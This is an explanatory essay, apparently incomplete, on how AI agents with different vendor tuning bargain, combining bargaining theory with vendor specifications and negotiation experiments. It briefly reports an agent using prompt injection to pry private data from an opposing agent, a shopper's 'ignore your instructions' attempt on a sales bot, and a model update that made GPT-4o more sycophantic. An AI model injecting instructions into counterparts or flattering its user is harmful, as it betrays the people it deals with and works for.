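# Who gains when nice AI agents bargain with hard AI agents

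## What makes one AI agent nicer than another?

An AI agent is a language model that a company has connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment, so that it can act for people as well as answer their questions. Some agents now negotiate for a person or firm, called the *principal*. They propose prices, answer counteroffers, and accept or refuse deals. The *vendor* is the company that trains and supplies the model behind an agent. The *counterpart* is the other side of the deal, whether a person, a firm or an agent acting for one. Vendors train their models differently, so one vendor's agent may give way where another's would hold out, and this difference can determine the price when the two negotiate with each other.

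### Sixty dollars to divide

Suppose a used bike is worth $100 to a buyer and $40 to its owner. Economists call these amounts *reservation prices*, the most the buyer would pay and the least the owner would accept. Any price between them leaves both people better off, and their gains always add up to $60, the *surplus* from the trade. The price only determines how the two principals split the surplus. At $70, each gains $30. At $90, the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $50.

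The two principals can also lose the whole $60 surplus. If the buyer's agent will not go above $55 and the seller's agent will not go below $65, they reach an *impasse* and part without a deal, although any price from $41 to $99 would have suited both principals. Hard bargaining can therefore either shift the surplus toward one side or destroy it.

The problem is difficult because neither agent knows the other side's reservation price. If the seller's agent learned that the buyer would pay $100, it could ask for $99 and wait.

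### Agents that bargain and agents that only buy

Some purchases involve no bargaining. If the owner lists the bike at $70 and will take no less, the buyer gains $30 whether her agent is soft or hard, because the agent can only buy or move on. So it matters which agents now in use haggle.

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate purchases. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed Pactum's agents across thousands of suppliers for "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases that would cost a large firm too much to negotiate one by one. It also reports that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, and that Alibaba's Accio equips agents to negotiate prices with suppliers. The closest real case to the bike example is FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a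 Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

It is less clear how independent these agents are. Liang and Xu write of a shift to "autonomous negotiation", whereas Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic's Project Deal* (2026) describes Pactum's agent as there to "assist" the negotiation, not lead it. These accounts may be compatible, because Liang and Xu also note that firms surround the model in working procurement systems with approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, so an agent can exchange offers without making the final decision. In Project Deal, summarized in *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, agents did all the bargaining on both sides, but this was a one-week experimental marketplace that Anthropic ran among its San Francisco staff with its own model, Claude.

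Personal assistants are a different case. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as always-on agents that work across the apps a user connects, within limits the user sets, with a separate check before they act. Under OpenAI's terms from September 30, 2026, users must instruct and monitor their Dots and are liable for the transactions the Dots make, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Dots can therefore buy things, but this usually involves no bargaining, because most online shops post their prices. A Dot with access to its user's email could in principle write to the bike's owner and offer $50. It is unclear how often anybody uses Dots, or Meta's personal agent Muse, that way.

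### Four things "nice" can mean

People mean at least four things when they call a negotiator "nice", and an agent can be nice in one sense and hard in the others.

An agent may concede readily, moving quickly and by large amounts. For example, a buyer's agent that has offered $50 might jump to $80 on its next turn when the seller's agent asks $95. It need not have any regard for the seller to do this. It may have a habit of meeting people halfway, or of treating the other side's last number as firmer than it is.

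An agent may also give weight to the counterpart's gain. A little algebra shows what this involves. Let the buyer's agent count each dollar that the seller gains as worth *w* dollars of its own principal's money. It then scores a deal at price *p* as

(100 − *p*) + *w*(*p* − 40).

With *w* = 0 the agent cares only about the buyer. With *w* = 1 the score is 60 whatever the price, so the agent has no reason to haggle. In between, it still prefers a lower price but may accept one that is too high. With *w* = ½, paying $150 for a bike worth $100 to the buyer leaves the buyer $50 worse off and the seller $110 better off. Half of the seller's gain is $55, so the score is +5 and the agent prefers this deal to none. Language models do not run this formula, but it shows why any agent with some concern for the other side also needs a firm ceiling. Milder versions occur in practice. In Anthropic's Project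 Swap, a book exchange between employees' agents, some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their principals' lists so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Honesty is a separate trait with two parts. The first is not lying, so if the buyer would pay up to $100, the buyer's agent doesn't claim that its client can't go above $60. The second is disclosure, which here means volunteering the $100 limit. Most people would consider an agent perfectly honest even if it kept the limit to itself, and an agent that reveals it loses most of its bargaining power. Disclosure about the bike itself is different. If the seller's agent mentions a crack in the frame, the price falls, but the buyer needs to know about the crack to judge whether the trade is worth making.

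Finally, an agent may be reluctant to walk away because it treats "no deal" as a failure. It will pay $99 for something worth $100 to the buyer, which is better than no deal because the buyer still gains a dollar, but the reluctance becomes a problem when the counterpart can detect it. It is also hard to infer this reluctance from results. Agents in Liang and Xu's experiments reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, which could reflect an aversion to impasse, but capable bargainers who didn't value agreement for its own sake would also settle nearly every time if there was something to gain.

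Politeness is not on this list, because an agent can thank the seller warmly and still refuse to go above $50. An agent can also be nice in one of the four senses and not in another. An agent that never lies but opens at $45 and leaves at $60 is honest and hard. One that invents a rival offer and then gives in anyway is dishonest and soft. A finding about one sense should therefore not be applied to another without further evidence.

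Each sense can bring the agent into conflict with its own principal. When a buyer's agent lets the price go from $70 to $80, the seller's extra $10 comes from the buyer it works for. But someone selling a bike to a neighbor's child may well want to let it go for $45, and an agent that does so on her instructions is serving her. The problem arises when the principal has not asked for the generosity or does not know about it.

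### Tuning, instructions and capability

An agent's niceness could come from three sources. One is *alignment tuning*, the training by which a vendor shapes how its model behaves, including how it treats people who are not its user. Another is the user's instructions. In Project Swap, half of the agents were told to be ruthless and half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. The third is capability, meaning how well the model calculates, plans and infers what the other side would accept.

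Liang and Xu's experiments help to separate these. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conduct 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. To compare vendors, they gave the models the same kind of prompt and used *self-play*, in which copies of one model take both sides. The buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. In the bike example, those shares would mean prices of $76, $70 and $58.

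This should be read with caution as a ranking of niceness. The same model played both buyer and seller, so a buyer's share of 70% means that Qwen did better as a buyer than as a seller, not that it is soft or hard overall. A model may be nice in one role and hard in the other. Vendors also differ in more than alignment tuning, including training data, model size and methods for teaching reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the vendor matters for the split, but it cannot show that a deliberate choice about how to treat counterparts is the reason.

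Instructions had a larger effect. Liang and Xu set each agent's patience by telling it how much of a deal's value to treat as lost with each further round of bargaining. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the study's design could explain. A firm can tell its agent to bargain as if delay didn't matter, even when it does. To that extent, the firm can make a soft agent harder by changing its prompt.

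An agent's lack of capability is easy to mistake for kindness. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A buyer's agent that pays $105 for the bike is more likely to have miscalculated than to be generous. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent may accept it. This check would block the $105 purchase, but it wouldn't stop an agent from settling at $95 when it could have had the bike for $60.

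### What vendors ask of their models

Instructions only work within the limits that a vendor's training sets, and some vendors publish the behavior they are aiming for. The most detailed text is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which is built around a ranking of whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its adjustable ones, then instructions from developers (firms that build products on the model), then those from users. Weak defaults, which context alone can override, come last.

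By default, OpenAI's October 2025 edition says the model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", which would cover the bike's owner. But this is a user-level rule, so explicit instructions can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a chatbot to hide from customers that it runs on GPT-4. When a customer asks, the chatbot replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI marks this answer as correct, but notes that people who use its models to mislead others may breach its usage policies. By the same logic, an agent whose principal tells it to claim a limit of $60 might comply, and the responsibility would fall on the principal. Keeping the buyer's $100 limit from the seller is even easier to justify, because OpenAI defines lying by omission as withholding what would materially change the *user's* understanding, which does not obviously cover the seller's.

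OpenAI leaves much less room for concern about the counterpart's gain. One of its fixed rules forbids the model any goal that its instructions do not entail, and OpenAI expressly rules out acting as an enforcer of morality. An agent that gave away $10 of the buyer's money because the seller seemed hard up would break that rule. But where instructions are ambiguous, the model should assume that its user has a weak preference for kindness, among other things. It can therefore be generous when it guesses that the user would want that, though a user who doesn't can prevent it with a one-sentence instruction.

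The same edition also provides for something very like a reservation price. Before a model starts a multi-step task, it and the user should agree on a scope, which can include a maximum cost and the points at which the model must stop and ask. The model may not exceed that scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If the scope set a maximum cost of $100, the generous agent in the formula above could not pay $150.

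The "user" in OpenAI's scheme is not always the principal. In another example from the *Model Spec*, a shopper tells a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, and OpenAI wants the bot to refuse politely. Here the dealer is the principal, in the role of developer, and the shopper is the counterpart. The bot's duties of honesty toward users therefore protect the counterpart, unless the dealer has explicitly ordered otherwise. When two agents deal with each other, however, the other side's messages will often reach the model as tool output, which OpenAI gives no authority.

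OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company leans toward the people giving the instructions. OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument has some force in bargaining, because a vendor whose agents softened every deal out of concern for the other side would be moving money between strangers on a large scale without being asked. But tuning agents to be purely loyal also affects who gets what, and the people who lose out did not choose the vendor either.

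OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new edition as a guide for situations that instructions do not address. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A bargaining counterpart is plainly among those affected, but what the norms imply depends on the kind of deal. For example, an opening offer of half the asking price is normal at a flea market but insulting in a salary negotiation.

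Other changes point the opposite way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had dropped language about kindness and loving humanity, and had moved the rule on controlling side effects from the fixed rules to those a user can override. He regrets both changes but judges the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. So the revision probably leaves the principal in charge of how nice the agent is.

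Published intentions are also limited evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI says in the 2025 edition that its models do not yet fully reflect the text. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their own vendors' specifications, reports significant gaps. It also notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree), against OpenAI's stated policy. That failure concerned users, but a model that tends to agree with whoever is writing to it would also do a poor job of protecting the buyer's $100.

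### Anthropic's questions for lawyers

In a document it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to stay honest and considerate toward people Claude does not represent while working for those it does. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Emphasizing character leaves more to the model's judgment in each case, and the hard cases in bargaining arise when consideration for the seller costs the buyer money.

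Anthropic seems to regard the question of how agents should negotiate as unsettled. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that it was consulting law firms on the subject. According to Colliander's account of the story, two people with knowledge of the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses being considered include haggling over goods, settling disputes with customer service and negotiating a better salary offer. According to 凤凰网, one source described research into "negotiation norms" for models dealing with each other. Anthropic declined to comment, so the reporting relies on unnamed sources.

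Lawyers are a sensible comparison because they have long had to combine loyalty to one side with duties to others. The comparison has limits. A client can usually ask her lawyer why he settled at $80, and she knows he is not also acting for the other party. In the bike sale, copies of the same model may well be bargaining on both sides.

Anthropic has explored the idea of a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander likens it to a power of attorney. The buyer of the bike might sign one that lets the agent pay up to $100, forbids false statements, and requires the agent to call her before agreeing to anything above $80. This would not settle how generous an agent ought to be, but she would knowingly decide how generous hers could be.

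Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Some wariness is justified, because in negotiation experiments by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, one agent tried to extract private information from its opponent through prompt injection, slipping instructions for the model into an ordinary message. A trusting buyer's agent might reveal the $100 figure in response. But an agent that suspects every message may mistake an honest offer of $60 for a trick and leave without the bike.

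## What does bargaining theory predict when a soft agent meets a hard one?

In most of economists' mathematical models of bargaining, the softer side gets less money. The models differ on whether hardness also shrinks the total surplus. If both agents know that a bike is worth $100 to the buyer and $40 to its owner, softness moves money from one principal to the other, but the surplus stays at $60. If neither agent knows the other side's reservation price, hardness also affects whether the sale happens.

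### Dividing a known sixty dollars

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people who know each other's preferences should expect to gain from a deal. He listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, without modeling offers and counteroffers, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. No other available deal can be better for both sides. If the two sides' positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen must not change the outcome, and neither must changing the scale used to measure each person's satisfaction.

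The agreement that meets these conditions, called the Nash bargaining solution, is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains. For the bike, the product at price *p* is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 40). It is largest at $70, where each side gains $30 and the product is 900, compared with 800 at $80 and 500 at $90.

Now suppose the buyer's agent values each dollar of the seller's gain at *w* dollars, as in the earlier formula, while the seller's agent cares only about the seller. If the seller gains *s*, the buyer gains 60 − *s*, and the buyer's agent scores the deal at 60 − (1 − *w*)*s*. The product to maximize is therefore

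*s* × [60 − (1 − *w*)*s*],

which peaks at

*s* = 30 / (1 − *w*).

With *w* = 0 the seller gets the usual $30. With *w* = 0.25 the seller gets $40, so the price rises from $70 to $80. With *w* = 0.5 the seller gets the whole $60. At any higher *w*, the price passes $100 unless the buyer has set a ceiling.

The nice agent is weaker for two reasons. It is more willing to concede, because each dollar it gives up lowers its score by only 75 cents. It also has more to lose if the talks fail, because its score counts the seller's gain as well as the buyer's. At $70 its score is 37.5, compared with 30 for the seller's agent.

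If both agents have the same weight (below 1), these effects cancel and the price returns to $70. The buyer's $10 loss comes from the difference between the agents. In this model, a hostile agent even gets its principal a better deal. A seller's agent that counts each dollar of the buyer's gain as a loss of 25 cents gets $36 for its principal from a buyer's agent that is indifferent to the seller's gain.

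How much the price changes depends on the conditions a bargaining rule must meet. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) chose different conditions from Nash's and derived a rule that gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. Suppose the buyer sets a firm ceiling of $100. Nash's rule still gives a price of $80 when *w* = 0.25, because the ceiling removes only deals that the agents would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives about $74, because the ceiling limits what the seller can hope for. The kindness of the buyer's agent raises the price she pays by $10 under Nash's rule and by about $4 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

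Nash also assumed that the two sides are equally skilled. His solution therefore has nothing to tell a buyer whose agent simply miscalculates.

### Patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the exchange of offers. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts it or refuses and makes its own proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. In the best-known version, a deal loses some of its value with every round. Let *d*₁ be the fraction of a deal's value that remains for the first proposer after one round of waiting, and *d*₂ the corresponding fraction for the other side. A patient bargainer has a *d* close to 1.

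The first proposer should offer just enough to make waiting pointless. Call the share it keeps *x*, and call the share that the other side would keep as proposer in the next round *y*. The other side will accept anything worth at least *d*₂*y* today, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both sides have *d* = 0.9, the first proposer gets 53% of the surplus. If the other side's *d* falls to 0.8, the first proposer's share rises to 71%. In the bike sale, when the seller's agent goes first, the price rises from about $72 to $83 because the buyer's agent is slightly less patient. Letting the buyer's impatient agent go first would help her only a little, lowering the price to about $79.

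Neither side waits in this model, because the first offer reflects how much each side would lose by waiting. An agent can therefore lose a lot through impatience without any visible sign, such as a long negotiation or a sudden concession.

Patience usually depends on real circumstances, such as whether a buyer needs the bike by Monday. Prompted patience had a large effect in Liang and Xu's experiments, but both agents knew about it. A firm that privately tells its agent to act patient may gain less, because the counterpart has no reason to offer more until it notices the patience.

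The result also depends on the form of the cost. Rubinstein proved that when each round costs each side a fixed sum, a first proposer with the lower cost gets everything. A seller's agent that loses $1 a round would take the whole $60 from a buyer's agent that loses $1.10. Few people would expect that in practice, so the formulas are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

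Fear of an impasse weakens a bargainer much as impatience does. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), both sides choose how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that talks break down. Two similar bargainers split the surplus evenly, but if one is more risk-averse, that one gets less. An agent that treats "no deal" as a failure is in a similar position to the more risk-averse bargainer.

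### How a hard agent loses the sale

So far every negotiation has ended in a deal, because both agents knew how much there was to share. Now suppose the seller has no use for the bike, so any price is a gain for him, and his agent doesn't know what the bike is worth to the buyer. Every value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. The seller's agent names one price, which the buyer's agent must accept or reject.

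At a price *p*, the buyer's agent accepts if the bike is worth more than *p* to the buyer, which happens with probability (100 − *p*)/100. The seller's average gain is *p* times that probability. The average total gain is 50 − *p*²/200, which falls as the price rises because more buyers who value the bike at more than nothing go without it.

| Price asked | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
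|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 75% | $18.75 | $28.13 | $46.88 |
| $50 | 50% | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| $75 | 25% | $18.75 | $3.13 | $21.88 |

A seller can gain from being somewhat hard. Raising the price from $25 to $50 earns the seller $6.25 more on average, although the buyer loses more than twice as much. Raising it again to $75 helps neither side. The seller's average gain falls back to $18.75, the same as at $25, and more than half of what the trade was worth at $25 is lost.

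In this case, a seller's agent that gives the buyer's gain a weight of 0.25 would ask about $43. That costs its principal only 51 cents on average and gains the buyer $3.83, because extra sales almost offset a small cut from the most profitable price. When the surplus was known, the same weight cost the nice agent's principal $10, all of which went to the other side.

Concern on the buyer's side has no such benefit. A buyer's agent with a weight of 0.25 would accept a price of $50 for a bike worth only $37.50 to the buyer, because it counts the seller's $50 as $12.50. A seller's agent that knows this will ask $66.67 and sell as often as before, so the buyer's average gain falls from $12.50 to $4.17. Capping the price at the buyer's own value prevents this, because the agent then accepts the same offers as a selfish one.

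Most negotiations allow more than one offer, which can reduce the sales a hard seller loses by opening high. Suppose the seller's agent asks $75, then $50, then $25, and the buyer's agent takes the first price below the buyer's value. The seller now earns $37.50 on average and still sells three times out of four. The high opening price loses no sales that a price of $25 would have made, because the agent later comes down to $25. The agent also charges keen buyers more than reluctant ones, which economists call price discrimination.

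This works only because the buyer's agent gives in early. If it expects the price to fall and waits for $25, the seller earns $18.75. In the extreme case, called the Coase conjecture, a seller who can revise her price very quickly ends up charging everyone what the least eager buyer would pay. A buyer's agent that is willing to wait therefore protects its principal, even if it never makes a tough counteroffer.

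Language models seem to bargain in a similar way. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. The model that opened far above its cost and then came down in measured steps won both the largest share and the most deals. So an agent can make a hard opening demand and be flexible later, and it loses sales by being stubborn at the end.

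### Why no set of rules saves every good trade

One might hope that a better procedure would stop agents from losing deals this way. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can do so completely. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one object. Each side knows its own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw from a continuous range. The two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no bargaining rules can have all of the following properties:

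- the trade happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does
- each side does best by acting on its true value
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider has to put in money

The proof covers every possible set of rules, including haggling by email. For any set of rules, a coordinator could privately ask both sides for their values and then carry out the strategies they would have used. If a trader would gain by lying to the coordinator, she was not using her best strategy under the original rules. It is therefore enough to study rules under which both sides report truthfully.

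The difficulty is that each side must gain at least as much from honesty as from lying. A buyer with a high value can act as if her value were lower, so the rules must leave her enough of the gain to make that unattractive. The same holds for a seller with a low cost, who can act as if it were higher. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the possible gains from trade average $16.67, but the rewards needed to keep both sides truthful average $33.33. An outsider would have to pay the remaining $16.67.

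In that example, the best rules produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a simple game, first studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson, already achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average of the two only if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a cost of $40 does best to ask $51.67, and a buyer who values the bike at $100 does best to offer $75, so they trade at $63.33. But a buyer who values it at $60 should offer only $48.33, so she and the seller miss a trade worth $20.

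The theorem applies to agents that misstate their values whenever doing so benefits them. It doesn't cover an agent that a vendor has trained to state its principal's reservation price even when misstating it would get a better deal. The average gains below are for the same game and assume that each agent knows which kind it faces.

| Which agents name their true reservation price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
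|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Only the buyer's | $3.70 | $11.11 | $14.81 |
| Neither | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |

Two candid agents complete every worthwhile trade. If only one agent is candid, the total gain is still slightly larger than if neither were, but the candid agent's principal gets about half of what a guarded agent would have earned. In the $100-and-$40 case, the seller's agent raises its asking price to $60 once it knows that the buyer's agent will name $100, and they trade at $80 instead of $63.33.

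The choice of agent is a prisoner's dilemma. Each principal does better with a guarded agent whatever the other side uses, but both do better when both agents are candid than when both are guarded. These incentives affect the pressure on vendors.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception to their own impossibility result. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, with equal chances, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. Markets with many traders also do better. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper, describes a design by McAfee that keeps every trader truthful, needs no subsidy, and loses at most one trade, between a pair who were nearly indifferent to it. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. That is probably little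 help to a firm making thousands of small purchases, since it has every reason to be neutral about the risk in each one.

Concern for the other side also prevents some lost trades, though usually not all of them. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* shows that altruistic agents trade private goods more often than selfish ones do. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, however, a seller's agent with any weight below 1 still asks a price above zero and loses some sales. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) examines a different motive, in which a trader considers how she would fare if everyone acted as she does, and chooses her behavior before knowing whether she will be the buyer or the seller. In one of the settings it analyzes, this removes the inefficiency entirely. An agent that chooses a rule to suit both roles may therefore lose fewer trades than one that only values the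 counterpart's money.

### Agents that never yield

The agents above were hard because they gained from it. An agent may also refuse to move simply because its instructions forbid it, for instance if its principal wrote "never sell below $80". In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied bargaining in which each side has some chance of being obstinate in this sense. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts that share or better, and rejects anything less. A flexible bargainer can pretend to be obstinate.

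Pretending to be obstinate works very well against an opponent known to be flexible. Suppose the seller's agent insists on $80, and the buyer's agent comes from a vendor whose agents always give way in the end. If the seller's agent really is obstinate, the buyer's agent gains nothing by waiting. If it is only pretending, it has no reason to stop, because it expects the buyer's agent to give way. The buyer's agent therefore does best to pay the $80 at once. Abreu and Gul, who credit this argument to Roger Myerson, note that it holds even if real obstinacy is rare, as long as the two sides can make offers frequently. A slight reputation for obstinacy gets the seller an extra $10 without delaying the sale of the bike.

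When both sides may be obstinate, neither wants to be the first to show that it is flexible, because that means accepting the other's demand. The result is a war of attrition. Suppose the buyer's agent insists on $60 and the seller's on $80, so that each demands $40 of the $60 surplus and would get $20 by giving in. A flexible agent is willing to concede at any moment, including the first, so its expected payoff is at most the $20 it could have had immediately. The two principals together therefore expect at most $40. Delay destroys at least a third of the surplus, even though the agents almost always reach a deal eventually.

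The model also predicts how long this takes. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, gives the rate at which side *i* concedes as

*r*ⱼ(1 − *α*ᵢ) / (*α*ᵢ + *α*ⱼ − 1),

where *α*ᵢ and *α*ⱼ are the shares that the two sides demand and *r*ⱼ is the rate at which waiting costs the other side. This is exactly the rate that leaves the other side undecided between waiting and conceding. If waiting costs each side a tenth of a deal's value per day, and each agent has a 1% chance of being truly obstinate, the standoff can last 46 days. After that, both agents can conclude that the other will never move. The chance of this is only one in 10,000.

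Greed weakens an agent's reputation for obstinacy, so a moderate demand that an agent will not abandon can beat an extreme one. Suppose the seller's agent insists on $85 and the buyer's on $64, with the same 1% chance of obstinacy and the same cost of waiting. The seller's agent now has the greedier demand, and Levin's formulas imply that it gives in immediately 82% of the time, because it offers so little that the buyer's agent loses hardly anything by waiting. A flexible buyer's agent can expect about $32 of the surplus and a flexible seller's agent $24.

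Abreu and Gul also show that the delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become very rare, provided that bargainers can imitate many different demands. The two sides then divide the surplus according to how patient each is, and split it evenly if they are equally patient. How much of a concern standoffs are therefore depends on how many agents really are inflexible. Inflexible people may be a small minority, but the proportion could be much larger among AI agents, because a single line in a prompt is enough to make one inflexible.

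*'Take it or Leave it' Offers* models bargaining in which a side can threaten to end the talks unless the other accepts. If only one side can make that threat, the outcome is efficient and bargaining power shifts to that side. A hard agent that can credibly walk away may therefore get more money and waste less time than one that just waits and repeats its demand.

### More than one thing to trade

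If the two sides bargain only over price, one gains whatever the other concedes. With several issues, they can also trade things they value differently, but an agent that hides what its principal wants may prevent this.

In an early example from Nash, Bill and Jack can barter nine small possessions but have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, his toy 4 and 1, and his knife 6 and 2. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. The product of their gains is largest when Jack trades his pen, toy and knife for Bill's book, whip, ball and bat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

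Suppose instead that each boy's agent admits to wanting only one thing, the knife for Bill and the book for Jack. If they swap just those, Bill gains 4 and Jack gains 2. Their total gain falls from 17 to 6, mainly because Jack keeps the pen, which he hardly wants. Neither agent made an unreasonable demand, and both boys are still better off by their own valuations.

If Bill and Jack also had money, they could do slightly better. Each item would go to whoever valued it more, for a total gain of 18. Bill would then pay Jack enough to leave each with a gain of 9. A firm that buys from a supplier can normally do the same, because the two can adjust the price to compensate for concessions on delivery dates or warranties. Its agent can therefore seek the largest total gain without settling for the smaller share.

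Disclosure is still risky. If Jack's agent learns how badly Bill wants the pen, it can demand Bill's box as well, which is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Bill would still gain 8 and might well agree, but their combined gain would fall to 14. An agent can reduce this risk by revealing which terms matter most to its principal without revealing how much she would give up for them.

Private information also grows quickly with the number of terms, so an agent that says nothing about its priorities leaves the other side a lot to guess. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, needs three numbers to describe what each side privately knows when they bargain over only two assets.

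### Predictions that experiments can test

If concern for the counterpart works as the weighted formula implies, a nice agent should do worse against a hard agent than against another nice one. An experimenter can test this by pairing the same nice agent with each kind of opponent. The prediction assumes that neither agent can deal with anyone else. A seller with five interested buyers may well prefer the one whose agent is easiest to deal with. In *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games*, Montero found that altruism can be profitable when bargainers compete for partners. In her model, where proposers are chosen at random, the most altruistic player earns the most money if the players are patient enough, though the advantage shrinks as they become even more patient.

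Theory predicts that patient agents get better prices, and evidence from people supports this. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid less. Theory also predicts that informed bargainers settle at once, but this is less certain. Busch and Wen showed in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995) that even fully rational bargainers with perfect information may delay if how they treat each other during the disagreement affects what they earn until it ends, as it might in a strike. Liang and Xu's agents needed about three rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25.

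A purely self-interested buyer's agent should accept a price of $99 for a bike worth $100 to its principal, but people often refuse such offers. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* could explain its subjects' behavior only by including a bias against unequal offers, along with learning and rational calculation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies language models also rejected low offers unless the experimenters told them to maximize their own payoff. A sense of fairness can thus make an agent harder, and a seller's agent that expects the buyer's agent to accept any gain will lose some sales.

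Bargaining theory predicts that most impasses will occur when there is little to gain from a deal. In the split-the-difference game, every missed trade is worth less than $25. Experimenters who give their agents a large surplus to divide should therefore expect almost every pair to agree, and they cannot conclude from this that hard bargaining is harmless. To measure the harm, they need pairs with a small surplus. They also need pairs for whom no deal makes sense, so that they can distinguish good judgment from eagerness to agree. Social preferences complicate the comparison with theory. Bierbrauer and Ockenfels tested trading rules designed for selfish people and found that a non-negligible fraction of participants did not behave as intended.

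Bargaining theory predicts that flexible bargainers will imitate obstinate ones. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, programmed obstinate players into a laboratory version of the Abreu–Gul game, and human subjects copied them, though some others gave way in their opening demands. The prediction may fail with AI agents because a model that doesn't consider what its opponent believes about it has no reason to build a reputation. It may also fail if agents meet only once under new names and have no record of each other to consult.

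Agents that share their priorities should reach a larger combined gain when several terms are open. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which human negotiators routinely overlooked such gains, even in cooperative settings, so AI agents could do better. Sharing will not help if both sides place the same value on each term, because they then have nothing to trade. If only one agent shares, the combined gain may rise while its own principal's gain falls, so an experimenter has to record each side's result as well as the sum.

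## Do friendly or ruthless instructions get better deals?

Bargaining theory predicts that a harder agent gets more money for whoever it represents, and the simplest way to make an agent harder is to tell it to "negotiate hard". In two markets that Anthropic ran among its own staff, such instructions gained people little or nothing, while a more capable model gained them noticeably more. In a prompt competition run from MIT, friendly agents closed more deals than cold ones but got less from each. Instructions seem to have mattered more when they gave an agent a method or a number than when they only described an attitude.

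### Telling an agent to drive a hard bargain

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each interview into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any message, and gave each participant $100 to spend. The agents then took turns in random order, posting listings and making offers in a Slack channel, and no human could step in. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listed items, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

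Some participants wanted a gentle agent. One said he would be dealing with coworkers and wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with a lowball offer. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggression, then compared their results with everyone else's.

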